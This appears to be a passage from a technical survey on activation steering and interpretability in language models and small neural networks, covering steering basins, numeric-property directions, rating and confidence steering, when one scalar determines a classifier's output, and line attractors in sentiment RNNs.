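The other test used a direction from the average English activation to the average Chinese one. If steering works by moving an activation into the neighbouring basin, the best strength should be near the point of lowest speed in that basin. The researchers compared choosing the strength this way for each activation with using the same strength for all of them. The table gives the percentages of winning tokens that were Chinese and clearly not Chinese, for 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The remaining winning tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

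| Steering strength | Chinese (Wikipedia) | Not Chinese (Wikipedia) | Chinese (other) | Not Chinese (other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference of means | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Same for all, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Lowest speed in next basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each activation | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's headline 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens is a relative drop, from 8.2% to 6.6% on other web pages. On Wikipedia, choosing the strength with the lowest speed gained only one of a possible eleven percentage points of Chinese tokens over the tuned strength. The basins therefore help predict how an activation will respond to steering, but their lowest points are only a rough guide to the best strength.

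### Normalisation

Normalisation is a tempting explanation for the jumps because a straight line between two activations passes closer to the origin than its ends do. Dividing by length then makes the direction change faster in the middle. If A and B have equal length and an angle φ between them, the direction turns

1 / cos²(φ/2)

times as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. This gives 1.33 for an angle of 60° and 2 for 90°. One normalisation could therefore produce a gentle S-shape, but a sharp jump would require A and B to point in nearly opposite directions.

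Rotating the activation at constant length removes this effect from the first normalisation, but plateaus still appear. Heimersheim and Mendel found their 40° plateau on such a path. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rotated activations in most of their experiments, and got similar results when they added the push instead of rotating. However, later layers normalise again, and a path with constant length at one layer generally won't keep it at the next, so rotation doesn't rule out every contribution from normalisation.

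Another experiment makes it unlikely that the final normalisation or the softmax creates the plateaus. In a comment below the 2024 post, Heimersheim reports changing the activation at layer 12 of GPT-2 small instead of layer 2. The difference between the real and random cases disappeared, although the changed activation still passed through the final normalisation and the softmax.

Keeping length constant makes sense even if normalisation isn't the main cause. Finlayson and colleagues found straight lines difficult to work with because, far from the origin, a block of layers only adds a constant to its input. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that small changes of angle increased the language-modelling loss of Pythia models up to 42.9 times as much as changes of length did, though the pattern was different in other architectures.

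### Noise suppression by later layers

The experiments fit better with an explanation in which many layers each shrink small disturbances, and these gradual effects compound into a sharp jump. Suppose each layer takes a point a fraction x of the way from A to B and moves it to 3x² − 2x³. A point at 0.1 moves to 0.028 after one layer and 0.0023 after two. The midpoint stays in place, but the curve of final position against starting position becomes 1.5 times as steep there with each layer, or about 58 times as steep after ten.

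How sharply the output jumps depends on how many layers follow the change in activation. In Qwen2 1.5B, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother jump when they replaced the activation after layer 7 instead of layer 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise describe plateaus, where the output barely changes, as more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, and not to attention.

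They also compared pairs of natural activations with pairs of artificial ones. Natural pairs had a peak in speed between them, which the researchers call a "velocity barrier", while artificial pairs usually shared one low-speed basin. A randomly chosen natural pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94 to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of artificial activation. This differs from the GPT-2 result, where artificial activations had no plateau. The GPT-2 experiment covered nearly the whole network, while the later one covered only a few middle layers, which may explain the difference.

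### Is superposition the reason?

A theory of why a network would suppress noise motivated Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap slightly. This causes weak false signals, so the network has to respond only to strong ones. For example, a push of length 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions moves the activation only 0.1 along each. If the network ignores signals below 0.3, this push has no effect, but a push of length 1 along a single feature does. The theory therefore predicts plateaus that end sooner along the directions of real features.

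Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by rotating activations towards two directions separately and then towards mixtures of them. They recorded the angle at which the response passed a threshold, set at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses. Let x and y be the parts of the push along the two directions, each divided by the amount that reaches the threshold on its own. The mixtures that just reach the threshold then fit the curve

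xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

A mixture works as well as a pure direction when p = 2 but needs a stronger push when p is larger. A network with p = 2 can't favour more directions than it has dimensions, so the theory requires a larger p.

For directions between contrasting concepts, such as wealth and poverty, p in Gemma 2 9B had a mean of 2.42 and a median of 2.30. Directions from a sparse autoencoder averaged 2.28, and directions found by searching for the largest downstream effect averaged 2.21. Three kinds of control direction averaged between 2.03 and 2.05. The difference was consistent, but it implies only a small effect. An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be pushed 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either direction alone, which is about 5% further when p = 2.3. The researchers argue that their directions only approximate the model's features and that this lowers p. In a small artificial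 network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones.

Other results fit the theory less well. Heimersheim and Mendel expected activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features to have plateaus like those of real activations, but *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that they don't. The theory could still be right if sparse autoencoders find the wrong features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention preliminary searches for directions with a high p, which found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

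Researchers also dispute whether small trained networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises the disagreement over a network with 50 units trained to compute 100 features. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that the network mostly exploits a shortcut in the task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim showed separately that a different training objective does produce computation in superposition.

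In the same comment thread, Lawrence Chan objected that plateaus don't require superposition. A model that performs well should give similar answers to slightly different versions of an ordinary input, but it need not be equally stable around activations that never occur. Heimersheim replied that this explains why to expect plateaus but not how the network produces them, though he agreed that his results didn't distinguish between networks with and without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list learned robustness as an alternative explanation. They also suggest that real activations might lie on a lower-dimensional curved surface, and that later layers might move slightly displaced activations back onto it. Both alternatives could produce plateaus without a fixed set of feature directions, so a sharp jump on a line map isn't evidence that the line follows a feature.

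## Can one direction put many answers in order?

Moving a language model's internal state along a single direction can put its answers in rough numerical order. For example, the model can give later and later birth years for the same person, or higher and higher ratings for the same text. The order often has exceptions on individual questions, and the spacing of the answers and the positions of the boundaries between them depend on the question and its format.

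### Finding a direction for birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 and other models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They studied six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, longitude and latitude. For each property, they took 1,000 well-known people or places and saved the activation at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the network. They paired each activation with the model's numeric answer, correct or not.

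They then used partial least squares, a regression method that finds directions along which the activations vary together with a chosen number. Suppose four people have the activations (−10, −1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (10, 1), and the model dates the first two to 1850 and the last two to 1950. The activations vary most along the first coordinate, so a method based only on the largest variation would give (1, 0), which is unrelated to the year. Partial least squares weights each coordinate by its covariance with the year, which is zero for the first coordinate and positive for the second, so it gives (0, 1). It then removes the part of the activations that this direction accounts for and finds the next direction. Each direction is called a component, and the predicted year is a weighted sum of the projections onto all the components.

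R² measures the fit and is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. In Llama 2 13B, seven components predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91, but the best R² for elevation was 0.43. Shuffled answers and random activations gave no useful prediction. A single component reached 50 to 60% of the maximum R² for birth year, so projecting onto one direction orders people only roughly.

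As with any probe, a direction that predicts an answer may have no effect on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that could read from a model's activations whether a digit in an arithmetic problem would receive a carry. On 73 problems, pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not favour the answer with the opposite carry any more than pushing them in random perpendicular directions did. This direction alone doesn't control the answer, though the model may still use the carry in some other form.

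Heinzerling and Inui tested their directions by intervention. For each property, they took 100 new people or places, added one component at 80 different strengths, and recorded the model's answer each time. The strengths covered the range found in the training data. They summarised each series with Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the strengths and the ranks of the answers. It is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly.

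The researchers made each edit in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the name, because later layers can partly undo a change made in one place, an effect known as self-repair. The resulting map still has one axis, but it doesn't follow a line at a single layer. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so five edits of size t would add up to 5t if the layers in between did nothing. The boundaries therefore aren't directly comparable with those from a single-layer experiment. They chose the layers and tokens by a coarse search on birth years alone, which may have put the other properties at a disadvantage.

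### Karl Popper's birth year as a map

The paper prints Llama 2 13B's answers for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, at strengths 0.1 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. Here are the sequences for four of the components, with repeated answers merged:

| Component | Answers from strength −1 to strength 1 | Changes to an earlier year | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1815, 1888, 1619, 1883, 1882, 1887, 1902, 1929, 1932, 1941 | 2 of 9 | 0.91 |
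| 2 | 1902, 1930, 1940, 1955 | 0 of 3 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1858, 1887, 1902, 1934, 1958, 1980, 1984, 1980 | 1 of 7 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1880, 1882, 1902, 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968, 2012 | 0 of 7 | 0.98 |

If the whole year counts as the output, each answer has one or more winning regions. Along component 1, the answer is 1902 from strength 0 to 0.2, changes to 1929 at 0.3 and reaches 1941 at 0.7. At negative strengths, it first falls to the 1880s, then drops to 1619 between −0.4 and −0.7, and returns to 1888 at −0.8. Most years between these values don't appear at the printed strengths, though a finer grid might reveal some.

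A map is monotonic if every boundary moves the answer in the same direction. Components 2 and 5 meet this condition at the printed strengths, but components 1 and 4 don't. All four have the weaker property of a monotonic trend, which means that larger strengths tend to give later years.

Rank correlation measures the overall trend, so it can score a non-monotonic map above a monotonic one. Component 1 scores higher than component 2 even though its answer twice moves to an earlier year as the strength increases. Component 2's answer never moves to an earlier year, but it is 1902 at 13 of the 21 strengths, and these ties lower the correlation. Counting the moves to an earlier year would test monotonicity more directly.

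The jump to 1619 may occur because Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so a change in the highest-scoring second digit can move the answer by centuries even if the logits have barely changed. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) contains a clear case of a boundary at the second digit. Raising a single activation changed a model's free choice of a number between 1 and 30 from 17 to 15. Heinzerling and Inui likewise suggest that the way models split numbers into tokens contributes to the jumps in their results, but they did not test this.

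They also suspect that the model outputs some numbers because they are common in the training data. For example, the unedited model gives the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. At a strength of 0.1 along the first population component, the answer was 10 million. It was 1.3 billion from 0.2 to 0.4 and 7.5 billion from 0.5 onwards, roughly the populations of China and the world in recent decades. The rank correlation was still 0.98 because it ignores the size of the jumps.

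### Average effects

For Llama 2 13B, the paper reports average rank correlations of 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest property to predict from the activations but among the easiest to change in order. Longitude was fairly easy to predict (R² = 0.79) but hard to change in order. One reason may be that the longitude prediction used 17 components, while each edit used one. Longitude also wraps around at 180°, so no straight line can keep all longitudes in order.

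These averages need some caution. The paper also reports a mean effect of 0.85 in Llama 2 13B over nine properties, with a spread of 0.07. If the spread is a standard deviation, none of the nine values can be as low as 0.55, so the figures probably don't all come from the same calculation.

The paper also plots the average change in the answer against strength for each property, but averaging can hide reversals. If one person's answers go 1900, 1950, 1930 and another's go 1900, 1910, 1960, the average rises from 1900 to 1930 to 1945, even though the first person's answer drops from 1950 to 1930.

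### Birth year or size in general?

A direction that changes a model's answers about birth years might simply make every numerical answer larger. To check, Heinzerling and Inui pushed activations along the direction for one property and asked about another. In Llama 2 7B, the average rank correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for other properties. The gap was wider in the 13B model, at 0.85 against 0.58. They suggest that the smaller model relies mostly on a shared direction for size, whose effect depends on the question, while the larger model also has directions for particular properties.

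Some side effects are reasonable, such as the change in death years when pushing along the birth-year direction (a correlation of 0.68), since people born later should usually die later. But rank correlation doesn't measure how large a side effect is. An edit that moves a birth year by a century and an elevation by a few metres could get the same score for both. Telling small side effects from large ones would also require comparing the sizes of the changes, for instance relative to how much each property normally varies.

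*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) also found a representation that was less specific than it first seemed, this time in OLMo 2 7B. The study used prompts of the form "In [year], there", with years from 1000 to 4000, and looked at the tense of the verb the model predicted next. Copying the values along a small set of directions from one prompt into another also carried over the tense. In early layers, this worked more than 90% of the time even when the copied values came from a four-digit number that wasn't a date. The directions therefore seem to represent numbers that look like years, and the context determines whether the model treats them as dates.

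Individual neurons can also respond to numbers whether they are written as digits or words. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) shows two neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that responded nearly the same way to "17" and "seventeen". One neuron's activation rises steadily with the number, so it could put numbers in order. The other's activation peaks near 18, so a number below the peak and one above it can produce the same activation.

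A method from research on confidence might isolate a more specific direction. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) splits two related steering vectors into a shared part and parts perpendicular to it, then steers with only the perpendicular parts. Applying this method to birth year and population would show whether birth years still change in order without the shared part.

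### Comparisons between numbers

If birth years lie in order along a direction, then a question such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" should have a single boundary, where the answer changes from "No" to "Yes" as the second person's birth year moves later. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) made this kind of edit in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found directions with partial least squares and moved the second person's activation along the first component.

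The push changed many more answers than a random push did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, where Llama 3 was right at most 56% of the time, it changed only slightly more answers than a random push. The measure counts any changed answer, whether from "No" to "Yes" or the reverse, and the researchers did not study how the result depends on the size of the push. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the models use these directions to compare years, but it doesn't show that there is one boundary or that it lies where the two years are equal.

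Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the distance between the activations of two numbers depends mainly on their ratio, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. He then pushed activations by varying amounts along a direction for size while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In an early layer of Llama 3, the probability of an answer changed steadily with the push, by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as for random directions. In a later layer, where the ratio pattern was clearest, the effect was flat and hardly larger than for random directions. The direction is uncertain because he fitted it in 4,096 dimensions to only 26 numbers.

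If answers were spaced by ratio and position on the axis determined the answer, the region where 10 wins would be about ten times as wide on a line map as the region where 100 wins, and equal steps would multiply the answer by equal factors. The answers for Zittau's population don't follow this pattern. The first step multiplies the answer by 250 and the second by 130, the next two leave it unchanged, and the fifth multiplies it by about 6.

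The measured spacing also depends on the method for finding the direction. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions from partial least squares keep numbers in order but compress large numbers less than directions of greatest variation do. This is expected, because partial least squares fits the direction to the numbers themselves. Compression also differed between models, so there is no standard scale for converting steering strength into a number.

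*On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable effect for time. Moving an event's representation towards the start or end of a recording made the model more likely to answer "before" or "after", respectively. But each event had its own direction, calculated from a path of time representations, so the experiment doesn't show that one direction orders all events.

### Ratings

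Ratings from 1 to 5 are easier to map than years because each is usually a single token. If only a linear readout followed the push, ratings would become the model's top answer in order of slope, which is how fast each rating's logit changes as the push grows. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) steered ratings in five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. At several components, they computed the average difference in activations between texts with high and low ratings, then used these differences as pushes, all scaled by the same number.

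The direction found in one task also shifted ratings in quite different tasks. Vectors from grammar judgements raised Llama 3.1 8B's average rating for logical consistency from 3.32 to 4.98 at a strength of 2. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors from logical-consistency judgements moved helpfulness ratings from 2.32 to 5.00 at a strength of 3, and to 1.02 at −3. Random changes of equal size at the same places lowered Gemma's ratings in all 20 runs, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the increase.

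These figures are expected ratings, averages in which each rating is weighted by its probability. A model that gives 1 and 5 a probability of 50% each has an expected rating of 3, although it never gives a 3. The expected rating can therefore rise monotonically while the most likely rating jumps straight from 1 to 5. The paper gives one example of a boundary between neighbouring ratings. When Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake, a push along a learned direction in a single attention head changed its rating from 3 to 4 at a strength somewhere between 0.5 and 1.

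Vectors from yes-or-no questions didn't reliably raise ratings. Feldhus and colleagues describe the shifts as negligible, which is true of two models, but Qwen2.5 7B's average similarity rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08 and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 3.04 to 3.47. The researchers propose that a shared part of the network evaluates the text and separate later parts turn that evaluation into each answer format.

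### Confidence and changes of format

Steering a model's confidence also changes its average behavior steadily. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence while it chose whether to answer or decline each question. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, and the correlation between steering strength and this share was −0.99. Because this share is an average over many questions, the model could still have switched abruptly on individual questions, and it could have switched back on some.

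In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), pushing Qwen2 7B along a direction for correctness had a smaller effect, lowering its error rate on 617 questions from 61% at one end of the range to 52% at the other. According to the paper, a steady effect along one direction doesn't mean the model stores correctness in one dimension. In a separate test on five models, the best results came from using one to five dimensions.

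The effect of steering also depends on the token at which one adds the vector. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that steering at a token after the answer, before the prompt had asked for a rating, could raise or lower a model's stated confidence. The same kind of steering had no effect at the next token. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), steering at the answer token itself gave the most stable results.

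The clearest evidence on whether a map carries over to another prompt comes from *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026). The researchers found a direction for judging an answer correct or incorrect from prompts that asked for "Yes" or "No". They then used the same direction and strengths with prompts that asked for the letter A or B, and with prompts that swapped the meaning of the two letters. Three-quarters of the way through the network, one unit of steering raised the logit for "correct" relative to "incorrect" by these amounts:

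| Answer format | Change in logit difference per unit | Strength needed to close a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 2.39 | 0.42 |
| A or B | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| A or B, meanings swapped | 0.46 | 2.20 |

The last column follows from the slopes if the logit difference changes linearly. The push favoured "correct" on average in every format, so the order of the two answers stayed the same. But for the same initial gap, the boundary is about five times as far away in the last format as in the first, and lies beyond 1, the largest strength tested. At nine-tenths of the network's depth, the order reversed for the swapped letters, where the slope was −0.16 and the push made "incorrect" slightly more likely.

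## When does one scalar settle the whole decision?

In the last of those experiments, the same push favoured the same answer in most formats, but the boundary lay at a different distance in each. A single number determines the decision only if the boundary lies at the same value of that number for every activation. The projection s = v·h is then a sufficient scalar, meaning that any two activations with the same s have the same winning output, however much they differ otherwise. The decision boundaries in activation space are then parallel hyperplanes perpendicular to v.

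The condition is only interesting for simple scalars such as projections. If any function of the activation were allowed, the condition would always hold, because one could number the outputs and let the scalar be the number of the output the network chooses.

### Two outputs have one, three usually don't

In a linear readout with rows w and biases β, output i beats output j when

(w_i − w_j)·h + β_i − β_j > 0

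The logit difference between outputs i and j depends on the activation only through its projection onto w_i − w_j. If there are just two outputs, this scalar is therefore enough to determine the decision, whatever the weights are. In the "yes" and "no" example, the difference between the rows is (−1, 1.5), so the logit difference is −h₁ + 1.5h₂. This is −1.5 for A, −0.3 for B and −1.5 for C, and all three have their boundary at zero. They had no shared boundary along (0.6, 0.8).

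Three or more outputs have a sufficient scalar only if all the differences between their rows are parallel. Parallel differences are also enough. If every row has the form w_k = w₁ + c_k v, output k has the logit w₁·h + c_k s + β_k. The term w₁·h is the same for every output, so the winner depends only on s.

To see that the differences have to be parallel, suppose the winner depends only on s. Each winning region is then a slab between parallel sheets. Two neighbouring winners tie everywhere on the sheet between them, which is possible only if the difference between their rows is parallel to v. Applying this to each neighbouring pair shows that the rows of all the winners differ by multiples of v. The row of an output that never wins must also differ from theirs by a multiple of v. Otherwise the difference would have a component perpendicular to v, and moving far enough along that component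 would raise the output's logit above all of theirs.

Three rows in a large space almost never meet this condition by chance. In general, the winner among K outputs depends on K − 1 logit differences, so no single scalar settles a language model's choice from its full vocabulary. If a researcher compares only the logits of "yes" and "no", the difference between them is sufficient.

The proof assumes that the activation can take any value, but real activations don't fill the whole space. A scalar can be sufficient for all the activations a network actually produces without being sufficient for every point in the space. An experiment is needed to check whether a scalar is sufficient for the activations a given network produces.

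### What biases do

Suppose three classes have the logits 0, s − 0.5 and 2s − 2. The first class wins when s is below 0.5, the second when s is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the third when s is above 1.5. Without the biases, the logits would be 0, s and 2s. The first class would win whenever s is negative and the third whenever s is positive, while the second would only tie with the others at s = 0. More generally, if the activation contains only s and there are no biases, only the outputs with the largest and smallest slopes can win, however many outputs there are.

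Classes with slopes 0, 1, 2, … need biases 0, −θ₁, −(θ₁ + θ₂), … to place the boundaries at θ₁, θ₂ and so on. These biases fall faster and faster, as the upper envelope requires.

Another part of the activation can act as a bias. Let the activation be (s, c) and the rows (0, 0), (1, −0.5) and (2, −2), with no biases. When c = 1, the logits are the same as before. When c = 2, the boundaries move to s = 1 and s = 3. So s alone determines the decision if c is fixed, but if c varies and stays positive, the decision depends on the ratio s/c.

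Some classifiers are designed so that one scalar determines the output. In *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification*, Vargas, Gutiérrez and Hervás-Martínez (2019) trained image networks to reduce each input to one number, which ordered thresholds divide into classes. But these thresholds need not be decision boundaries, where the most likely class changes. In the standard logistic version, the probability of being in class k or lower is 1/(1 + exp(s − θ_k)), where s is the scalar and θ_k is the upper threshold of class k. With three classes and thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, the middle class has a probability of at most 24%, and one of the outer classes is always more likely. The thresholds have to be more than about 1.4 apart for the middle class to be the most likely at any value of s.

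In ordinary classifiers, the average activations of K classes tend to spread out evenly late in training, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two, according to earlier research described in *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026). For two classes the cosine is −1, so the averages lie at opposite ends of a line. For three it is −0.5, so they form an equilateral triangle. Networks trained to predict ordered categories can instead place the class averages in order on one line.

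### The second-largest of two numbers

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, includes a decision simple enough to follow from start to finish. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform small algorithmic tasks. In the task ARC has studied longest, a recurrent network has to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and updates the same activation, called the hidden state, after each one.

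With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC chose weights by hand that solve this case perfectly with two neurons:

1. After the network reads x₀, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). One of the two is always zero, and the first minus the second is x₀.
2. When x₁ arrives, the first neuron takes x₁ minus this difference and the second takes the difference minus x₁. After ReLU, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
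3. The logit for position 0 is the first neuron minus the second. The logit for position 1 is the second minus the first.

For the numbers 2 and 5, the hidden state is (2, 0) and then (3, 0). The logits are 3 and −3, so the model outputs position 0, which is correct because 2 is the smaller number. For −1 and −4, the hidden state is (0, 1) and then (0, 3), and the model outputs position 1.

After both inputs, the first neuron minus the second always equals x₁ − x₀. This difference alone settles the decision, and its boundary is zero. Scaling the direction (1, −1) to unit length would divide the difference by √2 but leave the boundary at zero. Before the second input arrives, the hidden state contains only x₀, and the boundary is wherever x₀ equals the coming x₁, so x₀ settles the decision only when x₁ is fixed.

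### Why the scalar doesn't explain the accuracy

ARC also trained a network of the same shape, with 10 parameters. It makes about one error per 13,000 pairs of numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. As in any network with two outputs and a linear readout, the logit difference is a sufficient scalar at the last layer, with a boundary at zero. This is also true of a network with random weights, which may do no better than chance. To explain why the trained network is accurate, one has to show that the earlier computation gives the logit difference the right sign.

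ARC did this by writing the logit difference, position 1 minus position 0, as a function of the two inputs. Since the network has no biases, its linear pieces are wedges that meet at the origin of the (x₀, x₁) plane. In each wedge, the logit difference has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The correct boundary is the line x₀ = x₁. In four wedges, comparing a₀ with a₁ is enough to show that the sign is always right. For example, if both inputs are positive and x₁ is larger, the difference is certain to be negative when a₁ is larger than a₀. In the other two wedges, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network's boundary is very close to the correct line.

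This small mismatch accounts for the error rate. If the coefficients differ by a fraction ε, the boundary tilts by about ε/2 radians in each of the two wedges, so the network makes errors over a total angle of about ε out of 2π. With ε = 1/2,048, the error rate is about 1 in 12,900.

ARC considers this network fully understood. Its criterion compares the surprising facts in an explanation, measured in bits, with how much selection training applied to the weights. The explanation here uses about 40 bits, 22 of them from the two near-equalities. ARC wouldn't accept the same wedge-by-wedge check for a much deeper network, which could have far more pieces. The 32-parameter network for three numbers, which is 98.5% accurate, already required arguments from approximate symmetries. ARC says only that it "more-or-less" understands that network.

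### Ten outputs and a spiral

A larger network in the collection has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and picks the right position 95.3% of the time. ARC has put substantial effort into this network without fully understanding it.

No projection s of the network's hidden state can determine its output, even for the states that actually occur. Multiplying all ten inputs by a positive factor doesn't change which is second-largest. Because the network has no biases, this also multiplies the hidden state, s and every logit by the same factor, so the winner stays the same. If s alone decided the winner, every positive s would therefore have to give one output and every negative s another. An s of exactly zero, which ReLU can produce, could give a third. Three positions would cover only about 30% of the correct answers, far below the network's accuracy.

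ARC identified what several neurons compute. One approximately holds the largest number up to the previous step (or zero, if all the numbers so far are negative), and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Others combine these into the maximum of all the numbers except one, minus the latest number. This is useful because the maximum of all the numbers except the largest is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the remaining neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the handmade design. ARC also has no weight-based estimate of the trained network's accuracy that can compete with testing it on random inputs. When announcing a later contest, ARC reported that its estimates beat such testing for wide feedforward networks but broke down as depth grew.

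An informal analysis by Martin Keane, in comments on the LessWrong forum, suggests how the hidden state might encode ten positions. Keane found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and that the readout turns the angle along the spiral into scores for the positions. A smaller correction helps distinguish the position of the largest number from the position of the second-largest. Keane also found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% when all but the two largest inputs are set to zero. The analysis is unfinished, and Keane had not yet turned it into the kind of accuracy estimate ARC asks for.

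An angle fits the scaling argument well because doubling a hidden state changes its length but not its direction. But an angle needs two dimensions. A point at distance r from the origin and angle θ has coordinates r cos θ and r sin θ, and projecting it onto the first axis gives only r cos θ. If ten positions are 36° apart on a circle with r = 1, the positions at 36° and 324° both project to 0.81, and the ten positions have only six different projections. Using only half of the circle would remove these duplicates, but a change in r could still give one position the same projection as another.

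Using both coordinates removes the problem. If the readout has ten rows of equal length at the same ten angles, each output's logit is proportional to r cos(θ − θ_k), and the output whose angle θ_k is closest to θ wins. Each output then wins over a region 36° wide, without any biases. This idealises the readout that Keane describes, since the real network has 16 dimensions and a less regular spiral.

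### Counting good and bad words

Recurrent networks that classify reviews as positive or negative come closer to using a single scalar throughout. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four types of recurrent network on film reviews, Yelp reviews and single sentences. With two classes, one scalar is always enough to determine the final decision. The researchers wanted to know what the hidden state does while the network is still reading.

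A search of a network trained on Yelp reviews found about 500 fixed points, which are hidden states that barely change when the network receives an empty input. They lay along a nearly straight curve that pointed in the same direction as the readout. Words like "amazing" moved the hidden state one way along this line, words like "horrible" moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. Such a line is called a line attractor because a hidden state that leaves the line drifts back towards it, while a state on the line stays where it is.

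The network can therefore use the position on the line as a running total. A displacement decays as exp(−n/τ) after n words, where τ is the time constant. Along the line, τ was about 1,000 words, so about 84% of an early displacement remains after an average review of 175 words. Along the next slowest directions, τ was about 100 words, so only 17% remains. Displacements along most other directions decayed much faster.

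Counting positive and negative words explains most of these networks' accuracy. On Yelp reviews, the best recurrent network scored 95.8%, against 93.4% for a simple classifier that ignores word order. On film reviews, the simple classifier was slightly better than all four recurrent networks. The line attractor appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset, although one simple recurrent network learned a different solution. The line attractor only approximates the full computation. A linear version of the network's update rule was off by about 10% after one word, and these errors accumulated enough over a whole review to make its classifications much worse.

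The running total also doesn't capture the meaning of phrases such as "not bad". In a follow-up paper, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review and found that accuracy fell by about 4%. They traced the drop to words like "not" and "extremely", which push the hidden state off the line. The state returns over the next five to ten words, and until then the network processes incoming words differently. These pushes lie mostly in one plane, with negations on one side and intensifiers on the other.

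They also trained a network on an artificial language in which "good" adds 1 to the total and "not good" subtracts 1. Suppose two hidden states both have a total of zero, but the network has just read "not" in only one of them. If the next word is "good", the total becomes −1 in that state and 1 in the other, so the two states give opposite answers. In the middle of a text, the position along the line is therefore sufficient only if no word like "not" is still in effect.

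### More classes, more dimensions

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, extended this work to other kinds of classification. The number of dimensions that the networks used depended on how the classes were related:

| Task | Shape of the fixed points | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Line | 1 |
| Three news topics | Triangle | 2 |
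| Four news topics | Tetrahedron | 3 |
| Ratings from one to three or one to five stars | Part of a plane | 2 |
| Two independent emotion labels | Square | 2 |

For N unrelated topics, the networks used N − 1 dimensions, the same as the number of logit differences that determine the winner. A word such as "football" moved the hidden state towards the corner for sport, and the corner nearest the final hidden state determined the predicted topic. The same pattern held in artificial data with up to ten classes. When the labels are independent, the network makes N separate yes-or-no decisions. One scalar settles each label, but determining the full combination takes all N.

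The result for star ratings is more surprising because the networks used two dimensions, which the researchers interpret roughly as sentiment and intensity. The five ratings have an obvious order, so a single scalar with suitable biases could have produced all of them. But one "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars instead of being ignored. Artificial reviews with both a sentiment and an intensity score reproduced this behaviour, while those with only a sentiment score didn't. So even when the answers have an order, that isn't enough to show that one scalar decides between them.

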